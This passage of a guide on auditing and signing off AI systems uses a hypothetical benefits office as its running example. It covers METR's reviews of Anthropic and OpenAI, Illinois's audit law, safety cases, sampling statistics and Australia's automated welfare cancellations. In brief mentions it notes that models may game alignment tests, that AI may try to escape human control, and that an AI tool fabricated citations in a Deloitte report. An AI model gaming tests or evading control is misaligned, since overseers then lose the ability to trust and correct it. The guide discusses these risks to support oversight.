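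METR's access made a difference. In August 2026 Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it accepted that it might plausibly exceed that factor overall. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a comparison nobody could have made from the public report alone.

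But METR could not show the public most of what had persuaded it. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate reason, and METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgement on the central point. The benefits officer would be in much the same position if a supplier's auditor shared its conclusion but withheld the error counts. A customer can see more than the public by requiring, in the contract, access to the full report under a confidentiality agreement.

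METR's independence is also in dispute. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things evaluators need, and excludes evaluators who hold shares in the company they assess. A month earlier, SE Gyges had argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if its staff had to meet the legal independence standard for financial auditors. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges adds that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it.

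METR's record offers some reassurance. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR also disclosed that one member of the autumn team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it asked a colleague without that conflict to review the person's work. Still, Bot Mutiny reports METR's warning that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Under the longer-term arrangement that began in October, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it decides which material falls within the categories it may redact. METR's position is weaker than a bank examiner's because a bank cannot send the examiner away, an objection SE Gyges raised when Anthropic first proposed embedding evaluators.

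Audits of fast-changing systems also go out of date quickly. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports weaknesses found during three weeks of deep access to OpenAI, but it covers the monitoring system only as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI has since said that it fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR, the auditor, has not checked the fixes (Reuters, *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*, 2026). Someone deciding in November whether to rely on the system would therefore have an independent assessment of the old version but only OpenAI's word about the new one.

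### The audit duty in Illinois

METR's work depends on companies agreeing to it, but Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, will make annual independent audits compulsory for developers that make the most advanced models and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says this requirement begins on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the act takes effect. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. The California and New York laws on which Illinois partly modelled its act do not require such audits.

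LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarises the act's rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results, which should give a company less control over the process than Anthropic had over METR's. But the auditor checks whether the developer complies with its obligations, one of which is to write and follow its own framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer could comply fully with a framework that other experts consider too weak. ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar problem, although the act prescribes more of what the framework must cover.

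The Illinois audits will have little bearing on the benefits officer's claim. If the supplier built the benefits model on a large developer's model, the audit might provide some assurance about how that developer handles catastrophic risks, but it would not show whether the finished system can distinguish weekly from fortnightly pay.

### Whether AI audit is ready to rely on

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the act as a possible move from disclosure to outside verification. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, values outside evaluators but worries that people are discussing verification too early. Cotra points out that AI companies rarely make standardised claims that somebody could prove false. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control.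 Models may do well on alignment tests because they learned during training to game them.

The UK government reached a similar view of the wider market in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). It judged the standards too immature to accredit AI assurance firms against, and proposed starting with a code of ethics and a skills framework for the people who do the work.

Others think auditors can start now if they make clear how thorough each audit was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of leading AI companies. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems. The highest, which will take further research to reach, is continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Like the accountants' terms "reasonable" and "limited", these levels would help a reader distinguish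 a brief inspection from a deep one. They would also show directly how far the auditor had to trust the company, which the accountants' terms do not.

A graded scale of audit rigor can mislead people who mistake the level for a rating of the system itself. A rigorous audit may find that a system is dangerous. Buyers could also start asking suppliers for a particular level without reading the auditor's findings, as some already do with certificates.

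Much of this disagreement is about which claims auditors can test. Under ISAE 3000, an accountant can accept an assurance engagement only if suitable criteria exist for judging the subject. Cotra argues, in effect, that nobody has such criteria for the risk of losing control of AI. The benefits office has them for its stops, because the law sets the income limit and most files contain evidence of income. An auditor could draw a random sample from the locked batch, have independent specialists decide the cases, and give an opinion on whether the error rate was below 2%. At the office's usual £20 a file, deciding 149 stops would cost about £3,000, plus the auditor's fee.

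When there are no criteria for judging a supplier's claim, the officer should ask the auditor for findings rather than an opinion. For example, if the supplier claims that the model will remain fair to groups nobody has yet tested, an auditor can report which tests the supplier ran and the results, but has no sound basis for concluding that the claim is true.

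## Assembling the evidence, signing with conditions and withdrawing

Before signing, the benefits officer may have a legal opinion, a random sample, a test of the reviewers and an auditor's report. An assurance case sets out in writing how these support the statement the officer will sign. It puts that statement at the top and lists below it the sub-claims that must all be true for the statement to hold, each with its evidence and a note of what would defeat it.

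Companies that run nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long written such arguments, which they call safety cases. In November 2026 OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced them for its AI models. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

### A short case for the benefits office

Version 4.2 of the benefits model cannot pass, because too many of its stops are still wrong after review. Suppose that in September the supplier delivers version 5, which gets only 20 of 2,000 stops wrong. Caseworkers still decide every stop and catch 12 of the 20, so eight wrongful stops go ahead. The officer doesn't know these figures and has to rely on evidence like this:

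| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The office may lawfully stop a payment on the evidence it uses | A written legal opinion on the rule itself | A change in the law, or a tribunal ruling against the office |
| The list contains every renewal | The number on the list matches the payment ledger | A separate queue, such as the 400 handwritten renewals |
| No more than 2% of the stops that go ahead are wrong | Reviewers from another office decided 313 random stops afresh and found two errors | A third error, or signs that these reviewers miss errors |
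| No more than 3% are wrong in any listed group | The same reviewers decided 99 random stops in each group and found no errors | One error in any group's sample |
| Fewer than 3.3% of continuations are wrong | The reviewers decided 299 random continuations and found three errors | Five or more errors |
| Somebody can halt the letters in time | A drill in which the duty manager held back a batch | A letter that went out during the drill |

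The office should fill in the last column before it gathers the evidence, or people will find reasons to dismiss a bad result.

### Why strong evidence does not simply add up

The top claim is true only if all six sub-claims are true. If the officer thinks each is 95% likely to be true, and the doubts about them are unrelated, the chance that all six are true is 0.95^6, or about 74%. If the doubts are related, the chance could be anywhere from 70% to 95%.

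Several pieces of evidence for the same sub-claim can strengthen it only if they could fail separately. Suppose two checks would each pass a bad model one time in 20. Both will pass it only one time in 400 if their errors are independent, but they might still both pass it one time in 20 if they use the same files and the same people's answers.

A shared source is easy to overlook when the results look so different. The office could have a random sample, a table comparing confidence scores with correct answers, and an error rate estimated with a judge model, all based on the same 300 files. If the caseworkers who decided those files counted redundancy pay as income by mistake, all three would be affected. The case should state which files and whose decisions each item depends on. Tribunal decisions and wages confirmed by employers would be separate evidence.

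### The Nimrod safety case

The main criticism of assurance cases is that people write them to support a conclusion they have already reached. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who led the independent inquiry into the accident, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably escaped during refuelling in flight and ignited on a hot pipe.

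The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case in the years before the accident, and that safety case should have identified this danger. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE presented the job as complete although it had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

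Defenders of assurance cases reply that an independent challenger should attack the case before anyone signs. The Nimrod case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ supported the sign-off without having read BAE's reports. Besides independence, the challenger therefore needs time, access to the files and an instruction to write the best argument that the claim is false. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has similarly argued that analysts should look for ways a system could be unsafe rather than argue that it is safe. OpenAI's safety cases need such a challenger too, because the company that writes them also wants to release the models. An outside evaluator with the kind of access METR had could do this.

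In the benefits office, the challenger might be a welfare rights adviser or an experienced caseworker from elsewhere. Suppose they discover that the reviewers who decided the random stops found only 80 of 100 seeded errors. Two errors found in 313 files then give an upper bound of 2.5% after allowing for the errors the reviewers miss, which is over the limit. The office would need a fresh sample of 392 stops with no more than two errors, and 124 clean files in each group instead of 99. The sample of continuations still passes, with an upper bound of 3.2%.

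### A record of one or two pages

Haddon-Cave recommended making safety cases much shorter and calling them "risk cases". The benefits officer could keep the full case on file and sign a summary such as this:

| Entry | What the officer might record |
|---|---|
| Claim | For September's renewals, using version 5 and the income limit in force since 1 April: no more than 2% of stops and fewer than 3.3% of continuations are wrong, and no more than 3% of stops in any listed group |
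| Evidence | Legal opinion, 12 March. Test of reviewers, 10 September. List matched to ledger, 24 September. Samples of 392 stops (two errors), 124 stops in each group (none) and 299 continuations (three), 26 September |
| Known gaps | Reviewers cannot detect undeclared cash earnings. The claim that fewer than 1% of continuations are wrong over a longer period has to start again with version 5 |
| Dissent | The challenger objected that only 40 stops concern people paid every four weeks, too few for a sample to test. Caseworkers then rechecked all 40 |
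| Conditions | A caseworker decides every stop. A second caseworker checks every stop for a household in rent arrears before the letter goes out |
| Expiry | The signature covers September only. The office may reuse the legal opinion and the test of reviewers until 31 March |
| Who can stop the system | The duty manager, or a named deputy, can hold back all letters the same day without asking the director |

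The dissent entry should include the objection in the objector's own words and the officer's answer. If the entry is always empty, the challenger is probably not doing much.

The Aqua Book, the UK government's guidance on producing and checking analysis, divides responsibility similarly. In the 2015 edition, a commissioner requests the analysis, an analyst does it, and an analytical assurer makes sure the checks were adequate. The analysis should be repeatable, independent, grounded in reality, objective, open about its uncertainty and robust. Officials should follow the current edition, which may define the roles differently. The benefits office's model needs more frequent checks than most analysis because it affects another 20,000 decisions every month.

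A written record also helps when the decision-maker changes. The Committee on Standards in Public Life's *Artificial Intelligence Seminar* (2024) considered who is then responsible for AI advice. A new benefits officer should read the record and sign a new one rather than rely on their predecessor's signature. Participants at the seminar also noted that when an algorithm produced exam grades in 2020, decision-makers had been told what it would do and had chosen to use it, but the algorithm was blamed when people disliked the results. A signed record makes it harder to shift the blame in this way.

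### What ends a signature

Evidence can go out of date before its expiry date. To notice this, the office needs to know what was normal when it started using the system. Chakraborty (2026), in *Beyond the Questionnaire*, proposes that public bodies use the first weeks of live use to record a baseline for the mix of cases, the accuracy and the differences between groups, with limits that trigger an alert. The project team would then sign the system over to the people who run it. The proposal is untested, but most of these figures are easy to collect.

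The sign-off no longer applies once the supplier changes the model, the surrounding software or the wording of the question. After a small update, the office can run 1,000 randomly chosen old files through both versions. If no decision changes, it can be 95% confident that the update would change fewer than 0.3% of similar decisions. Nobody has to work out the right answers for this test, but it doesn't work after a change in the law, because some of the old answers should then change.

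**A change in the cases.** Suppose 30% of claimants are normally paid fortnightly. With 20,000 renewals a month, chance would rarely move that share by a full percentage point. If it rises to 35%, the office should check extra files from that group. The model may still handle those cases well, so the official need not withdraw the signature for this reason alone.

If the reviewers find more than two errors in 392 stops, the officer does not sign. It would take about 12 errors to prove that more than 2% of stops are wrong, but if the office waited for that many before it stopped relying on the system, a system with 3% of its stops wrong would pass in about three months out of four. The people who want to keep using the system should therefore have to show that it meets the 2% limit. This rule will sometimes fail a good system. Version 5, with only eight wrongful stops, would fail about one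 month in eight, so the office needs a plan for those months.

**A rise in successful appeals** is easier to detect in quarterly totals than in monthly ones. Suppose four people normally win appeals each month. Chance alone would produce nine or more in about one month in 50, but if the underlying rate doubled, the number would reach nine in only about two months out of five. Twenty or more successful appeals in a quarter would be just as unlikely by chance, and a doubled rate would produce that many in about four quarters out of five. However, appeals arrive weeks or months after the decisions, and many people never appeal.

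### Retesting in every period

Brom and Weigang tested what happens to a confidence threshold when the cases change. They gave the Laya model streams of 9,000 short requests. The promise was that at least 95% of the answers accepted without review would be right.

The researchers introduced a change between the 3,000th and 5,000th request. In some streams, requests began to arrive on subjects missing from the model's training. In others, the researchers swapped the correct labels for certain kinds of request, so the same words now needed a different answer. A new income limit would similarly change the correct answers for a benefits model. They then checked whether the promise held in each block of 500 requests after the change.

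| What they did after the change | Blocks with a broken promise: new subjects | Blocks with a broken promise: swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Left the model and threshold alone | 94% | 96% |
| Retrained when checks showed the promise was almost certainly broken | 86% | 93% |
| Retrained every 3,000 requests | 83% | 62% |
| Reset the threshold in every block, using Learn then Test | 37% | 21% |

Resetting the threshold worked best but required people to label far more requests. They had to label 302 of every 1,000 when the requests had new subjects and 572 when the labels were swapped, compared with 110 and 133 when the researchers retrained only on strong evidence.

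The evidence-based approach reacted slowly because it required a 99% probability that the promise was broken and had only about 25 checked answers per block. Half the time, the first retraining came more than 1,900 requests after new subjects appeared and almost 2,800 after the labels changed. If each block were a month, the office would have relied on a failing system for four to six months.

Brom and Weigang had preregistered the claim that this approach would cost less than the best alternative, but the experiment did not support it. Their comparison with resetting the threshold was exploratory, and resetting had ranked last in their earlier tuning tests on shorter streams. The result is therefore a good reason to retest often, but weaker support for one particular method. In a third set of streams, a switch from Portuguese to English barely affected accuracy, and even the unchanged model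 failed to meet its guarantee in only 3% of blocks.

Even with the best method, the promise failed in more than a third of the blocks after new subjects appeared. Brom and Weigang conclude that after a change this damaging, a person must decide what to do about the model. The benefits office could not rely on adjusting the threshold each month to cope with a new law.

### An official who stopped relying on a system

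Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises people on unemployment payments who miss appointments or other compulsory tasks. After repeated failures, a person could have their payment cancelled for four weeks and have to apply again. Until April 2022, the law required cancellation if an official found that the person had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so the official also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate.

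Nobody changed the software, so it still cancelled the payment automatically when an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) missed the problem. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers understood the automation, and the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the new wording. Services Australia, which runs the payments, had asked about the removal of "must" while the law was still in draft, and DEWR answered that existing processes would stay the same.

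Both agencies ran quality checks, but on the assumption that the automated cancellations were lawful. As with Robodebt, a check against the system's own rules would have found nothing wrong.

Outside lawyers advising on a different matter raised the problem in September 2023. DEWR took almost six weeks to request formal advice and received a draft in March 2024. Natalie James, the department's secretary and most senior official, paused these cancellations on 4 July, almost ten months after the warning. DEWR's *Secretary's opening statement to Senate Education and Employment References Committee* (2025) gives the total as 985 decisions affecting 964 people.

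The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have paused the cancellations in September 2023, but thought the draft advice gave the department enough reason to act. By continuing, the department appeared to "pass the risk of the consequences for cancellation decisions to job seekers". It made no public announcement when it paused the cancellations, and did not tell the Ombudsman until November 2024.

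James later described a lower threshold for acting. She told the Senate committee in February 2025 that she had a duty to change the system if she had "reasonable concerns" about its lawfulness, and that she could pause decisions if she could not fix it at once. In DEWR's *Secretary's statement updating on the progress of assurance reviews* (2025), she said she had considered her legal duty, her confidence in the system and the effect on people. She paused further kinds of decision in September 2024, March 2025 and July 2025.

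Announcing a pause did not guarantee that the software stopped, and a further 45 people automatically lost payments that the pause should have protected. The benefits office's drill is meant to find this kind of failure. Repairs can also cause new faults. DEWR fixed an earlier defect that had kept people in the penalty stage too long, but the fix created another defect that affected 73 people.

The government commissioned the consultancy Deloitte to review the system. According to the Ombudsman, the review found that nobody could give assurance about the integrity of decisions made by the system in its current form. But the June version of Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) states that the work did not follow Australian auditing standards and gave no opinion under them. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025)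 notes that the review also excluded Services Australia's systems and human decision-making.

Deloitte's report cited works that did not exist. City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* attributes the errors to Deloitte's use of AI. Deloitte (2025) apologised to James and accepted that it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. The main finding may still be right, because the Ombudsman's separate investigation reached similar conclusions, but somebody should have checked the references before relying on the report.

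In October 2025 James committed DEWR, in *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program*, not to resume reductions or cancellations until it can clearly demonstrate that the process is lawful. The next secretary, Duggan, kept this condition. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (August 2026), Duggan made the October restart depend on successful testing, better guidance and additional safeguards. Two kinds of decision resumed on 26 October, and DEWR expects the rest to follow in early 2027. For the remaining decisions, the government has promised human involvement in key parts of the process, with discretion where the law requires it.

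The withdrawal was partial. DEWR continued to suspend payments until people got back in touch, and ACOSS (2025), which represents community organisations, counted a million suspensions in a year. Suspensions are easier to reverse than cancellations, and James said 90% of the people who reconnected had their payment restored before it was due. But if the remaining 10% is representative of all the suspensions, about 100,000 a year delay a payment.

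In 2022, Parliament had also required the secretary to set out protections for people using digital services, but gave no deadline. DEWR was still consulting on a draft in September 2026. Each condition in the benefits officer's record should therefore have a deadline.

### The pressure not to refuse

Refusing to sign can be expensive. If the benefits officer rejected all 2,000 stops from version 4.2 and the office paid everyone for another month, it would pay £510,000 to the 1,700 people who no longer qualify. If the officer signed after the usual review, 120 households would wrongly lose their payments, causing an estimated £106,000 of harm. A manager could use these figures to argue for signing, especially since only the £510,000 would come out of the office's budget.

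But the officer has other choices. The office could have different reviewers decide the 1,811 stops that caseworkers confirmed, for about £36,000. If these reviewers catch 80% of the remaining errors, 24 wrongful stops would be left, or 1.4%, which is within the limit. If they catch only 60%, the rate would be 2.8%, and the officer should still refuse. In the meantime, the officer can sign the continuations so that 18,000 people get their money on time.

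Such a plan works only if the office can still do the job without the model. Participants in the seminar held by the Committee on Standards in Public Life warned that automation could leave nobody able to do the work by hand or notice errors. The benefits office should keep enough trained staff to decide 2,000 stops twice, and agree the funding in advance. It also helps if a refusal automatically passes the decision to the director, as the US certifying officers' plan proposed. Otherwise a junior officer may face the same request every day until they give in.

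### Remedies for people already harmed

Pausing a system does not compensate the people it has already harmed. DEWR decided to review the cancellations of all 964 people under a compensation scheme for defective administration, because limits on arrears left no practical remedy in social security law. By the time of the Ombudsman's second report in December 2025, DEWR had repaid 604 people a total of A$872,963.80, according to The Point (2026). That is an average of about A$1,445 each.

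The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) examined how the department was putting things right. ACOSS reported that the Ombudsman found the department's approach neither fair nor reasonable. Repaying the missing money may also fall well short of the loss if somebody had to borrow or missed their rent. DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* explains that the government now offers compensation for non-financial loss as well as direct financial loss.

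In October 2026, more than two years after the first pause, DEWR began using its own records to invite claims from the people most likely to qualify. This is better than waiting for people to come forward, but they still have to apply. Shepparton News reports that many had to work hard to recover their money, including by finding detailed old documents. In his first report, the Ombudsman had suggested remedies for large groups, which would avoid handling every case separately.

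DEWR has argued that many people whose payments stopped because they did not reconnect may have lost nothing, since a large majority of people in that position reported having a job three months later. That may be true of many, but having a job by then does not show that a person could pay the rent in the meantime. The department would have to find out when each person's wages began.

The benefits office can record the system version, the rule and the facts behind every decision to stop a payment. If it later finds that version 5 misreads one employer's payslips, it can identify everyone affected, restore their payments while caseworkers check the files, and write to them without waiting for an appeal. The officer should make this a condition of signing and name the person who will do it.
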